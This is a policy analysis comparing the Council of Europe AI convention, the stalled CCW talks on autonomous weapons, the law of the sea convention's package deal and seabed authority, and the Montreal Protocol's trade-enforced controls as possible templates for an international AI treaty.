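The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, was the first binding international treaty on the subject. It is meant to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council is separate from the EU, though every EU country belongs to it. Its members negotiated the treaty with the EU and with observers including the United States, Canada and Japan. China and India took no part, nor did Russia, which the Council had expelled for invading Ukraine.

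The parties must uphold seven principles throughout the life of an AI system: human dignity and autonomy, equality, privacy, transparency and oversight, accountability, reliability, and safe innovation. They must assess the risks to human rights and democracy, tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, and give people whose rights it seriously affects a way to challenge the result. In *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, a study for the Global Public Policy Institute (GPPi) in Berlin, Hoxtell (2025) notes that these obligations apply existing rights to AI and create no new ones. Judges can therefore work with rights they already know.

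Once the treaty is in force, a conference of the parties (COP) will oversee it, discuss questions of interpretation and perhaps adopt protocols. The drafters left the parties to settle the COP's rules of procedure later, as the climate convention's negotiators did.

The negotiators argued longest over whether the treaty should cover private companies. The EU wanted it to cover them by default but let each state exempt them. The American delegation could accept binding rules only for government uses of AI and for contractors working on the government's behalf, because Congress had not decided how to regulate the rest. Canada, Japan and Britain supported the Americans, who mostly won. A party must still "address" the risks from companies acting on their own account, but it may do so either by applying the treaty's obligations to them or by taking other appropriate measures.

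States also have to declare whether they will apply the treaty's obligations to companies or take other measures. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists three declarations so far. Norway will apply the obligations to companies, and the EU will do so through its AI Act, the 2024 law that already regulates companies. Ukraine has chosen other measures.

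The two sides switched positions on national security. Hoxtell reports that American officials wanted the treaty to cover it, partly because governments that abuse human rights could then not join without accepting limits on their security services. The European Commission had no authority to accept such limits, because EU countries regard national security as a national responsibility and were excluding it from the AI Act at the same time. The treaty exempts national security activities, on the understanding that states will still conduct them in line with international law, and it does not cover national defence. According to Villalobos and Maas, it also makes an exception for work done before a system is deployed, so a laboratory could train and test even the most capable model largely outside the treaty.

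### Signatures without ratifications

By late October 2026, 20 states and the EU had signed the Council of Europe's AI convention, but only the EU had ratified it, in Chișinău on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention* (Wahl) says the treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them by members of the Council of Europe. At least four more are therefore needed, and because the EU is not a member, its ratification does not count towards the three. The EU signed on behalf of its 27 countries, none of which has signed separately, so as things stand the three would have to come from the 15 other European signatories, such as Norway, Switzerland and Britain.

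Five is a very low threshold, so the delay is not a good sign. It probably reflects a lack of urgency more than opposition, since small countries often wait for the EU and then need time to change their laws. The concession on companies was meant to attract the United States, which has so far signed but not ratified. Hoxtell considers it highly unlikely that the Trump administration will ratify.

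Hoxtell expects the general principles to age well, because they do not depend on any particular technology, but thinks the exemptions will probably limit what the treaty achieves. The companies seem to have reached the same conclusion early. Meta, Microsoft and IBM were among those that took part in the talks, but business attendance fell sharply after a July 2023 draft showed that the treaty would require little of them. Campaign groups had more to say, but governments limited their input by keeping them out of the drafting group.

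He does see some hope in the Council's 2001 convention on cybercrime, which began in much the same way and gradually spread far beyond Europe. Villalobos and Maas draw a less hopeful lesson from it. India has never signed that convention, partly because it had no role in writing it, and many countries likewise had no part in the AI talks.

### Autonomous weapons and the consensus rule

The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) consists of a short parent treaty and separate protocols on particular weapons, and a state must accept at least two protocols to join. It has had one success that bears directly on AI. In 1995 the parties banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely. They tightened the rules on landmines the next year, and in 2003 they added a protocol on clearing unexploded munitions after a war. They have added no protocol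 since.

Since 2014, governments have used the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) to discuss autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. In 2023 the parties told a group of experts to formulate "elements" of an instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding. The CCW works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision. The UN General Assembly can vote, and in December 2024 it passed a resolution for further talks on these weapons by 166 votes to 3, with Russia voting against.

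The expert group's work came before the CCW's Review Conference in Geneva in November 2026. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led a push to negotiate a binding treaty within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a report in the Guardian. An overwhelming majority wanted a mandate for a binding treaty, but after an all-night session the conference asked states "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations. Ziegler (2026) describes the outcome in the title *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. In three years the parties had moved from drafting elements of an instrument to drafting the instrument itself, but had not decided whether it would be legally binding.

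According to Bot Mutiny, the Guardian attributed the collapse to Russian objections. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) and CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also name the United States. Under the consensus rule, either country could have caused the collapse alone, but if both objected, a change of government in one of them would not be enough to unblock the talks.

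### The UN's panel and dialogue

States have been able to set up AI institutions faster in forums where they can vote. The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. In February 2026 it appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, over American objections. Members serve for three years, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. Each year they must summarize the evidence on AI's risks, opportunities and effects, to inform policy without prescribing it. The panel's remit excludes military uses, so it cannot help with the question that has divided the Geneva talks.

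The Dialogue is an annual meeting where governments, companies, researchers and campaigners discuss how to govern AI. It first met in Geneva in July 2026 and will meet in New York in 2027. The Assembly asked the panel to present its first report at the Dialogue, and the co-chairs to write a non-binding summary of the discussion.

A new convention could use both the panel and the Dialogue. The panel could give the scientific advice that Cass-Beggs and colleagues wanted from a commission, much as the IPCC served the climate talks before there was a treaty. Governments could first discuss a text in the Dialogue. Neither body could do the work of the proposed agency. The panel cannot require a company to hand over test results or a government to report an accident, so it depends on published research and on what people choose to tell it. The climate convention, though weak in many ways, obliges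 every party to report its emissions in a common form, whereas no one is obliged to report anything comparable to the UN on AI.

### Whether a framework takes the place of rules

Critics of this model fear that a framework without protocols becomes a substitute for rules. Governments sign it, the public assumes somebody is dealing with the problem, and the pressure for anything stronger fades. Villalobos and Maas also warn that a weak convention could create an "illusion of comprehensive international regulation".

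The Council of Europe's convention offers only weak support for the fear that a weak treaty gives governments an excuse not to pass stronger laws. The EU passed its much stricter AI Act during the treaty talks, and its negotiators shaped the treaty to fit that law. The United States had no comparable federal law before it signed and did not need a treaty as an excuse for lacking one. In both cases the treaty seems to have followed domestic politics. Its weakness is that it requires little that governments were not already willing to do.

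The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is better evidence for the critics. States that want binding rules on autonomous weapons have spent twelve years in this forum, where any one party can block agreement. They have stayed mainly because the largest military powers are members, though they were always free to leave. When CCW members agreed to only weak limits on landmines in 1996, Canada invited willing governments to negotiate elsewhere, and they signed a full ban in Ottawa the next year. Norway led a similar effort that produced a treaty banning cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China have stayed out of both bans, which is why many governments hesitate to take that route again.

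Advocates of a framework have two replies. The first, familiar from the climate convention, is that a vague treaty is better than none because its COP can fill the gaps over time. This is true only if the COP can take decisions. The second is to design the treaty so that parties cannot stop at the first step. Villalobos and Maas would oblige states to negotiate listed protocols, perhaps by a deadline, but a government that dislikes a protocol could let the talks drag on without agreeing to anything. Cass-Beggs and colleagues' proposal to prepare the first protocol alongside the convention is stronger, because a government that means to refuse the real duties would have to show it early, while it was still being praised for signing.

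Villalobos and Maas don't discuss how the parties would vote, although the voting rule is what stopped the majority in Geneva. If a convention let a large majority adopt protocols, the states that lost the vote would not be bound, because a protocol applies only to states that ratify it. The others could go ahead with the same secretariat and reporting system, instead of having to start again as the opponents of landmines did. Some powerful states might refuse to join a convention with this rule, but it would have let the majority in Geneva begin negotiating a binding treaty on autonomous weapons without waiting for Russia to agree.

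## The case for one comprehensive settlement, as in the law of the sea

A state that joins a framework convention can refuse every later protocol, but the 1982 law of the sea convention (UNCLOS) offers much less choice. A state that joins must accept its 320 articles and nine annexes as a whole. Article 309 rules out reservations unless another article expressly permits them (United Nations, 1982). The parties also agree in advance to take disputes to court. *UNCLOS Dispute Settlement System* (Beckman, 2013) describes compulsory settlement of every dispute over the convention as a general principle.

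A single treaty on AI could bring in countries with different aims by combining what each wants. If the treaties were separate, countries with leading AI companies might happily sign one against the theft of models, and countries without such companies might sign one on sharing AI's benefits, but each treaty would lack the members it needed most.

A few writers on AI have cited the convention for other reasons. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, notes that Paul Nemitz, an EU lawyer, took its institutions as a model for an AI regime, including an international court to enforce the treaty. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) groups it with aviation and shipping agreements as an example of common standards and continuous oversight. But most of the technical standards for ships are in other treaties, and the convention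 is unusual because it rests on a trade between so many different interests.

### The bargain of 1973 to 1982

States had already tried separate treaties. A UN conference in 1958 produced four, on the territorial sea, the high seas, fishing and the continental shelf, along with an optional protocol on settling disputes. Governments ratified the treaties that suited them, and very few accepted the protocol. The conference also failed to agree on how far from the coast a state's waters extended. A second conference, in 1960, fell one vote short of setting a limit.

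Meanwhile, claims to the sea spread. Chile, Peru and Ecuador claimed waters out to 200 nautical miles (370 kilometres), and Iceland and Britain clashed over cod. In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the UN, warned the General Assembly that the few countries with the right technology would soon divide up the deep seabed as well. The Assembly decided to deal with all the ocean issues together. In its introduction to the convention, the United Nations quotes the view that the problems of the oceans are "closely interrelated and need to be considered as a whole".

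Delegates from about 160 states met from December 1973. They agreed not to vote on matters of substance until they had exhausted every attempt at consensus. From 1975 the committee chairs wrote a single draft and revised it after each round, so governments argued over one document instead of dozens of competing proposals. Because no part was final until the whole text was, a delegation could make a concession on straits in the hope of gaining one on fishing, and withdraw it if that gain never came.

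| Group | What it gained | What it accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Naval and shipping powers | Free passage through straits for ships, submarines and aircraft | Coastal states' control of fish and oil out to 200 nautical miles |
| Coastal states | A 12-mile territorial sea and a 200-mile economic zone, with more seabed where the continental shelf extends further | Foreign ships in those waters, and payments of up to 7 per cent on output from the outermost shelf |
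| Island states such as Indonesia | Sovereignty over the waters between their islands | Sea lanes through them for foreign ships |
| Landlocked states | Access to the sea through their neighbours, and a claim to some surplus fish | Their neighbours' large new zones |
| Developing countries as a group | An international body to control deep seabed mining and share the proceeds | Private companies mining alongside that body |

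The negotiations over straits show how the trade worked. Widening the territorial sea from three miles to twelve would have put more than 100 straits, including Gibraltar and Malacca, entirely inside coastal states' waters. The American and Soviet navies both wanted their submarines to pass through submerged, so the two rivals took the same side. An AI negotiation would need at least one subject on which the United States and China agree, and keeping dangerous models away from terrorists is a plausible one.

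The gains were very unequal. The 200-mile zones put more than a third of the ocean under coastal states' economic control, and the largest zones went to countries with long coasts or scattered islands, such as France, the United States and Australia. Still, nearly every coastal state gained something.

In April 1982 the United States, which objected to the seabed rules, asked for a vote. The conference adopted the convention by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions, among them Britain, West Germany and the Soviet Union. Less than a year later, President Ronald Reagan proclaimed a 200-mile zone for the United States and said that his country would respect other states' zones and navigation rights under customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they consider them binding. The United States took much of what the package offered without joining it. A package deal gives states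 a reason to accept terms they dislike only if they cannot get its benefits without joining.

### Rules for an industry that did not exist

The convention's rules on the deep seabed are the part that most resembles an AI treaty. Potato-sized nodules rich in nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese lie on the floor of the Pacific, four to six kilometres down. By the 1970s several consortia were testing ways to lift them, and in 1978 one raised about 800 tonnes. Many forecasters expected commercial mining in the 1980s, so delegates assumed the industry would soon be very profitable and wrote detailed rules for it when it had only prototypes.

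Article 136, in the United Nations' *Section 2. Principles Governing the Area*, makes the seabed beyond national jurisdiction (the Area) and its resources "the common heritage of mankind". Under the old rule for the high seas, by contrast, fish belong to whoever catches them. No state may claim any part of the Area, and no company may acquire rights to its minerals except under the convention. All rights belong to humanity as a whole, and an International Seabed Authority acts on its behalf. Article 140 requires the Authority to share the financial benefits fairly, with particular attention to developing countries.

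The Authority is based in Kingston, Jamaica, and every party to the convention is automatically a member. All members sit in its Assembly, which sets general policy and elects the 36-member Council. The Council handles contracts and detailed rules. Half of its seats represent particular interests: large consumers of the metals, large investors in seabed mining, exporters of the same metals, and developing countries with special needs. According to the International Seabed Authority's *Structure and Mandate of the Council*, the other 18 ensure a fair spread across the world's regions. A Legal and Technical Commission of about 40 experts reviews applications and drafts rules. The convention also provides for the Enterprise, a mining company that the Authority would own.

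To apply to the Authority, a private company needs the sponsorship of a state party whose nationality it holds or whose nationals control it. Under the original system, the company surveys an area large enough for two mines and proposes how to split it into halves of equal value. The company does not know which half it will get, so it has good reason to divide the area fairly. The Authority reserves one half for the Enterprise or a developing country and signs a contract directly with the company for the other.

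Under Article 139, the sponsoring state must make sure that the company obeys the rules. This is a duty of due diligence, so if the company breaks the rules and causes damage, the state is not liable if it has taken "all necessary and appropriate measures" to secure compliance.

### What the industrial states refused

The 1982 terms went much further than a licensing system. Industrial states objected above all to the forced sale of technology, limits on output and a voting system under which they could be outvoted. They also worried that an international body with the power to make companies sell their technology might become a model for other industries.

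The United States, Britain and West Germany refused to sign the convention. They and several other countries passed national mining laws and agreed to respect one another's claims. According to *Between rocks and a hard place*, written for the American think tank CSIS, the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration issued four exploration licences in 1984 for the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, a vast nodule field between Hawaii and Mexico. Developing countries supplied nearly all the early ratifications. Without a change of terms, they would have been left with an Authority that had hardly any members able to fund it or to mine.

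From 1990 the UN Secretary-General hosted informal talks to rescue the convention. The Soviet Union was collapsing, metal prices were low and few people still expected mining soon, so governments could make concessions more easily. According to the United Nations, participants dropped the environment from their list of disputed issues because they no longer considered it controversial. It is now one of the main issues dividing members of the International Seabed Authority.

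The talks produced the United Nations' *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI of UNCLOS*, which overrides the seabed part of the convention wherever the two conflict.

| Subject | 1982 convention | 1994 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Miners must sell it to the Enterprise on request if the market does not supply it | The Enterprise and developing countries buy it on the market or obtain it through joint ventures |
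| Output | A ceiling tied to growth in demand for nickel | No ceiling, but limits on subsidies |
| The Enterprise | Parties finance its first mine | No duty to finance it, and it begins with joint ventures |
| Later changes | A review conference could impose amendments on every party by a three-quarters majority | No such power; the Assembly may review the system on the Council's recommendation |
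| Council | No seat reserved for the United States | A seat for the United States if it joins, and a power for each main interest group to block most decisions of substance |

The preamble of the United Nations agreement attributes the revision to "political and economic changes, including market-oriented approaches". States began applying the agreement provisionally in November 1994, when the convention entered into force. The United Nations' *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI* (1994) counts 151 parties to the agreement. Germany, Japan, Britain and most other industrial countries soon became parties to the convention. The United States signed the agreement, but the Senate has never approved either treaty.

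Developing countries gave up a great deal in the revision, and rich countries arguably got their way by staying outside the treaty. But the original terms would probably have produced nothing for anyone, because they did not bind the states with the money and the technology. The revision kept the common heritage principle, the Authority and the duty to share benefits. The clearest warning for AI is that a treaty requiring companies to hand over their best models would probably meet the same refusal, and AI companies have far more money than the mining consortia ever did.

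### The unfinished mining code and the American permits

The Authority has issued 31 exploration contracts, but companies cannot yet mine under its rules because the Authority has not finished writing them. It began work on mining regulations in 2014 and missed a target of 2020. In 2021 Nauru, a Pacific island state with about 12,000 people, used a clause in the 1994 agreement that gives the Council two years to finish. After that, the Council must consider an application even without regulations. The Council missed the two-year deadline in 2023 and another target in 2025. It has repeatedly said that nobody should mine until the regulations exist.

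Part of the trouble is that the Council can adopt mining regulations only by consensus, so any member can hold them up. By 2025, at least 33 states wanted a ban, a moratorium or a pause because scientists know so little about life on the seabed. Approving an individual mine is much easier. If the Legal and Technical Commission recommends an application, the Council can reject it only with a two-thirds majority that includes a majority in each interest group, and if the Council does nothing, the application normally passes after 60 days. The drafters made rejection difficult in 1994 to protect companies from political obstruction.

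Governments have not settled how to divide the proceeds either. They could pay the money out to states or put it into a Common Heritage Fund, proposed by the International Seabed Authority, that would spend it on shared purposes. There are no proceeds yet because nobody has mined commercially.

The Metals Company, a Canadian firm with exploration contracts through Nauru and Tonga, lost patience and turned to the United States. In April 2025 President Donald Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for seabed mining in international waters, and within days the company's American subsidiary applied to NOAA. ASIL Insights (2025), from the American Society of International Law, reports that the relevant paragraphs of the order seem to have followed lobbying by the company. It also treats the order as a continuation of the national licensing laws of the 1980s, which the United States never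 repealed. Clifford Chance's *The race to mine the seabed* (2026), a law firm's briefing for investors, describes the resulting regulatory framework as parallel to the convention.

The company wants to raise 3 to 20 million tons of nodules a year for 20 years, according to Michigan Public (2026). Northey's *‘Dot-com boom’?* (2026) reported that eight companies were seeking American permits by May 2026, some only for US waters. The Maritime Executive's *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size* puts the area under American claims in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone at about half the area the Authority has set aside there for mining. Companies made most of those claims in eighteen months, while the Authority has been issuing exploration licences for 25 years. Some claims overlap with the Authority's contracts and with areas it reserves for developing countries.

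NOAA certified The Metals Company's exploration application in 2026, and conservation groups sued in September, arguing that the agency had withheld documents the public had a right to see (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026). The company expects a decision on its licence and mining permit by mid-December (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026). Another applicant, Deep Sea Minerals Corp. (2026), announced on 4 December that NOAA had found its application for an exploration licence fully compliant. *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases* (Tomassoni, 2026) describes separate leases in federal waters, where the convention itself gives a coastal state the right to the minerals.

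China, the European Commission and the Authority's secretary-general, Leticia Carvalho, all condemned the plan for international waters. Carvalho argues that the ban on mining outside the Authority binds every state, including those that never ratified the convention. The United States replies that it rejected the seabed rules from the start and so never accepted them as custom, and no court has decided the question.

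The parties do have some leverage. Article 137 forbids them to recognise rights to minerals that anyone acquires outside the system, so a company with an American permit could have trouble selling or refining its minerals in most of the world. The Authority also controls the company's existing contracts. According to Mondaq's *Deep sea mining in 2026* (2026), the Council told its Legal and Technical Commission to keep investigating contractors that bypass the Authority, with a full report due in July 2026. The July session was also due to consider whether to extend the contract that Nauru sponsors.

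An AI authority could face the same threat sooner. A company that disliked its rules would need only one government outside the treaty that was willing to let it operate, and for the leading American companies that might be the United States.

### How the courts work

The convention lets parties settle a dispute however they like, but if they fail, Article 286 allows either side to take it to a court or tribunal that can make a binding decision. A state can choose in advance among four forums: the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) in Hamburg; the International Court of Justice in The Hague; ordinary arbitration; and special arbitration by experts on subjects such as fisheries. If the two sides have not chosen the same forum, the case goes to ordinary arbitration unless they agree otherwise, according to ITLOS's *Declarations of States Parties*. A state cannot block arbitration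 by refusing to appoint arbitrators, because the president of ITLOS can appoint them instead.

ITLOS has a separate chamber of 11 judges for seabed mining. Unusually for an international court, it can hear cases between the Authority and a private company over a mining contract. It has never had such a case, but an AI treaty that licensed companies would need something similar.

Governments accepted these courts only with exceptions. *Dislodging the compulsory dispute settlement mechanism* explains that a state that ratifies the convention accepts compulsory jurisdiction subject to Articles 297 and 298. Article 297 exempts many of a coastal state's decisions on fishing and research in its own zone. Article 298 lets a state opt out of cases about sea boundaries and historic claims, military activities, some law enforcement, and disputes that the UN Security Council is handling.

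An opt-out can work against the state that made it, as Argentina found in 2012. That October, Ghana detained an Argentine navy training ship, the *Libertad*, at the request of an investment fund that held unpaid Argentine debt. Argentina had excluded military activities from the courts' jurisdiction. ITLOS's *Declarations made by States Parties under article 298* records that Argentina withdrew part of its exceptions the same month. Argentina then began an arbitration and asked ITLOS for an urgent order. In December ITLOS ordered Ghana to release the ship, which sailed within days.

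Judges do not always agree on what the exceptions cover. In 2019 ITLOS treated Russia's seizure of three Ukrainian naval vessels as more like law enforcement than a military activity, and ordered their release. In 2022 an arbitral tribunal in the same dispute found that at least part of the incident was military and so outside its jurisdiction. *The Scope of Compulsory Jurisdiction and Exceptions Thereto* (2021), an empirical study of the case law, concludes that many rulings are hard to reconcile.

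A military exception would matter more in an AI treaty, because a government could call its most important AI projects military and keep them out of court. The drafters could narrow the exception, but the great powers would then be less likely to join.

### A ruling that China ignored

In January 2013 the Philippines began an arbitration against China over the South China Sea. China claims most of that sea with a line of dashes on its maps, and in 2012 it took control of Scarborough Shoal, a reef within 200 miles of the Philippine coast. In 2006 China had opted out of cases about boundaries, historic titles and military activities, so Philippine lawyers framed their case to avoid all three. They asked whether the convention allowed China's claims, and left aside who owned the islands and where the boundary ran.

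China refused to take part, and the five arbitrators went ahead without it. On 12 July 2016 they ruled that China had no legal basis for claiming historic rights to resources inside the line beyond the rights the convention gives it. They also ruled that none of the disputed Spratly Islands was large enough to support a 200-mile zone, and that China had broken the law by interfering with Philippine fishing and oil exploration and by destroying coral reefs. Chinese leaders had said that their new artificial islands were for civilian use. The arbitrators accepted this, so the military exception did not prevent them from judging the construction. They declined to judge a standoff around a grounded Philippine navy ship because it was military.

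The award is final and binding on China and the Philippines. China called it null and void, kept its artificial islands and still blocks Philippine boats at Scarborough Shoal, where it announced a nature reserve in 2025. The convention gives the winner of a case no way to make a powerful loser comply.

The award has still had some effect. Other governments cite it in diplomatic protests, and the Philippines wrote it into a national law in 2024. Smaller states have also followed rulings that went against them. India accepted a 2014 award that gave Bangladesh most of the disputed part of the Bay of Bengal, partly because a settled boundary let both countries explore for gas. Courts seem able to end a dispute when both governments gain from ending it, but they can do much less when a great power cares more about the outcome than about its reputation. An AI court might well settle a claim for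 damage between two middle powers, but governments could not rely on it to stop an American or Chinese training run.

### What would carry over to AI

The best idea to borrow from the law of the sea is trading concessions across issues. Countries without frontier developers could accept common security rules and agree not to shelter companies that evade the treaty. In return they could get computing power, affordable access to models and a claim to compensation when an AI system harms them. Countries with frontier developers would pay for some of this and gain open markets for models that pass agreed tests, as well as protection against theft. Each side would then have a reason to uphold the whole treaty.

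The law of the sea negotiators, however, could divide unclaimed territory, an advantage AI negotiators would lack. A 200-mile zone took little from the naval powers, since they kept their right to sail through it, and a coastal state could start licensing fishing boats almost at once. Most of AI's value already belongs to companies and their investors, so a generous share for one country has to be taken from somebody else.

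Sponsorship would also be useful because it lets an international body contract directly with a private company while a government remains responsible for supervising that company. However, a company may look for a lenient sponsor. Nauru could not pay for serious damage to the Pacific, and a small state that hosted an AI company for the fees would be in much the same position. An AI treaty could require a sponsor to show that it can supervise the company, and require the company to carry insurance.

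A mining company needs the Authority to grant it an exclusive and widely recognised right to a site, because investors will not spend billions on a mine if a rival may dig in the same place. An AI company has no such need, since it can train a model without anyone's recognition. To make a licence worth applying for, the parties would have to attach something to it, such as access to their markets or to advanced chips.

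Sharing the benefits of AI is harder in one respect than sharing money from seabed nodules, because access to a powerful model may be harmful. *International AI Institutions* describes a proposal by Ho and others for a "Frontier AI Collaborative" that would acquire or develop advanced systems and spread their benefits to member states. They warned that it could accidentally spread dangerous technology. Sharing revenue instead, or giving access to models only through a supervised service, would reduce that risk. An AI fund would be easier to finance, however, because AI companies already have customers and income, whereas a seabed fund has to wait for an industry to appear.

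The most serious objection is that a comprehensive settlement could take too long. The law of the sea conference took nine years to produce a text, and states took twelve more to bring it into force. If an AI conference opened in 2027 and kept the same pace, it would adopt its treaty in 2036, and the treaty would take effect in 2048. The package approach caused much of the delay, because a dispute over seabed mining held up rules on subjects that governments had largely settled. The delay did less harm than it might have, since states began to follow the rules on zones and navigation as custom long before the convention took effect in 1994. Governments waiting for an AI treaty would have little established custom on frontier AI to fall back on.

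A smaller package would avoid some of this. Negotiators could link two or three subjects, such as safety testing, access to computing power and compensation for harm, and leave military AI and the wider economy for later. States could also apply the treaty provisionally while their parliaments considered it, as they did with the 1994 agreement. Each omission would shorten the talks but also remove something that a reluctant government might have wanted in exchange.

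## The case for narrow controls enforced through trade, as in the ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol initially controlled eight chemicals, while the law of the sea convention covers almost everything people do at sea. The protocol came into force less than sixteen months after delegates adopted it in September 1987. Supporters of this model want the first rules on AI to be just as narrow and to cover only things that officials can count.

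### From the Vienna Convention to the Montreal Protocol

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) would drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine that destroys ozone. Manufacturers put these gases in spray cans, refrigerators and insulating foam. The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet radiation that would otherwise cause more skin cancer and damage crops. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978 and wanted others to follow, but the European Community, whose companies exported a lot of CFCs, preferred a cap on production capacity.

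Neither side gave way, so the Vienna Convention of March 1985 contained no limits. Its parties agreed to cooperate on research and share information. The convention did include an article on adopting protocols (Ozone Secretariat, *The Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer*), and delegates passed a resolution asking for a protocol on CFCs, by 1987 if possible.

Two months later, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about 40 per cent. This alarmed the public, though scientists did not establish that CFCs were to blame until after delegates had adopted the protocol. DuPont, an American company that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, endorsed international limits in 1986 because it expected regulation at home and did not want foreign rivals to escape it. An AI company that faces strict rules in its own country could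 support international limits for the same reason.

The drafters also made sure the protocol would not take effect without the main users of CFCs. It needed 11 ratifications, from countries that together accounted for at least two thirds of world consumption in 1986. An AI treaty could use a similar formula based on shares of computing power, instead of naming particular countries and giving each one a veto.

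### Limits, exemptions and deadlines

The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) limits how much of each group of chemicals a country may produce and consume. Consumption means production plus imports minus exports, so governments can calculate it from factory and customs records without inspecting refrigerators. The protocol weights each chemical by the damage it does to the ozone layer, so a tonne of halon-1301, a firefighting gas, counts as much as ten tonnes of CFC-11.

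The original limits were modest. Developed countries had to freeze their use of CFCs at the 1986 level and then halve it by the end of the century. The parties later tightened these limits, mostly through a fast procedure called adjustment, which binds every party without new ratification. LegaCarta's *Protocol to the 1985 Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer*, a summary from the International Trade Centre, explains that adding new chemicals required an amendment, which binds only the parties that ratify it.

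| Chemicals | Typical use | Final phase-out, developed countries | Final phase-out, developing countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halons | Fire extinguishers | 1994 | 2010 |
| CFCs | Refrigerators, spray cans, foam | 1996 | 2010 |
| Methyl chloroform | Cleaning metal parts | 1996 | 2015 |
| Methyl bromide | Killing pests in soil | 2005 | 2015 |
| HCFCs | Temporary replacement for CFCs | 2030 | 2040 |

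Separate schedules kept difficult cases from delaying easy ones. The parties could phase out halons, for example, even while farmers had few alternatives to methyl bromide. The parties can also exempt uses they consider essential, as they did for many years with asthma inhalers.

### The grace period and the Multilateral Fund

Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs and halons per person each year could delay their first limits by ten years. This wasn't enough for China and India, which were starting to make refrigerators for hundreds of millions of people. They joined in 1991 and 1992, after developed countries had agreed to pay.

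The Multilateral Fund covers the extra cost of complying, such as new equipment for a factory that gives up CFCs. Developed and developing countries have seven seats each on its executive committee, and if the committee has to vote, a decision needs a majority of both groups. Donors therefore cannot set the terms alone. Developing countries often complain that donors do so elsewhere.

In November 2026, the parties agreed on a budget of $695 million for the ozone treaty's fund for 2027 to 2029, the Ozone Secretariat reports. Only $360 million of this is new, and the rest is unspent money from earlier years. The previous three-year budget was $965 million. The fund is cheap for what it does, spending about $230 million a year, which is less than the largest technology companies now spend on data centres in a day. A similar fund for AI could easily pay for regulators and testing laboratories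 in poorer countries, though not for frontier models of their own.

### Expert panels and compliance

Article 6 of the protocol requires the parties to review their controls at least every four years, using advice from panels of experts. One panel covers the science of the ozone layer, another the effects of losing it, and a third the available technology and its cost. About 230 scientists from 30 countries prepared NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022), the tenth in the series. A group of 74 scientists approved its executive summary line by line, whereas government delegates approve the IPCC's summaries. The technology panel includes engineers from industry, who know which replacements work. This creates conflicts of interest, but it also gives the parties information that few governments have. An AI panel would likewise have to recruit from AI companies.

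A country that misses a target comes before an Implementation Committee of ten parties. Many countries report themselves. The committee usually recommends a plan with deadlines and some help from the fund, but the parties may also suspend a country's rights under the treaty, including its right to trade in the chemicals. The procedure faced its hardest test in 1995, when Russia announced it could not stop making CFCs on time. The parties restricted Russian exports, foreign donors paid to close the factories, and production ended in 2000.

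The committee is still active. In November 2025 the parties adopted all nine decisions it proposed, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025), a reporting service on environmental talks. The Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) records that the parties then could not agree on the committee's members until an extraordinary meeting in Bangkok in July 2026.

### Trade with countries outside the treaty

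Writers on AI are most interested in Article 4 of the protocol. It required parties to stop importing CFCs and halons from non-parties in 1990 and to stop exporting to them in 1993. The parties later extended the import ban to products containing these chemicals, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. They must also discourage the export of technology for making the chemicals.

The ban on trade with outsiders is flexible in two ways. First, the text published by the Ozone Secretariat lets parties trade with an outsider that has submitted data showing it fully complies with the controls, if the Meeting of the Parties finds that it does. Second, the text treats a state as an outsider for any chemical whose controls it has not accepted. A government that joined early and refused every later amendment could therefore lose its trade in the chemicals added later but keep the rest.

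The bans gave outsiders a strong reason to join, and no government challenged them under world trade rules. Every country eventually ratified the protocol. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025) describes this as a rare achievement.

### What the treaty achieved

The head of the Ozone Secretariat, Meg Seki, told the parties in November 2026 that they had phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances. The World Meteorological Organization reports that the amount of these substances in the Antarctic stratosphere has fallen by about a third since around 2000, relative to the level before the ozone hole appeared. The amount falls slowly because the gases last so long, with CFC-12 surviving for more than a century.

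The last full scientific assessment, published by NOAA in 2022, projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The next is due in full at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). This year's ozone hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, but NOAA (2026) attributes its size to unusual weather and says the recovery is still on track. The hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if levels of ozone-depleting chemicals in the atmosphere were still as high as in 2000.

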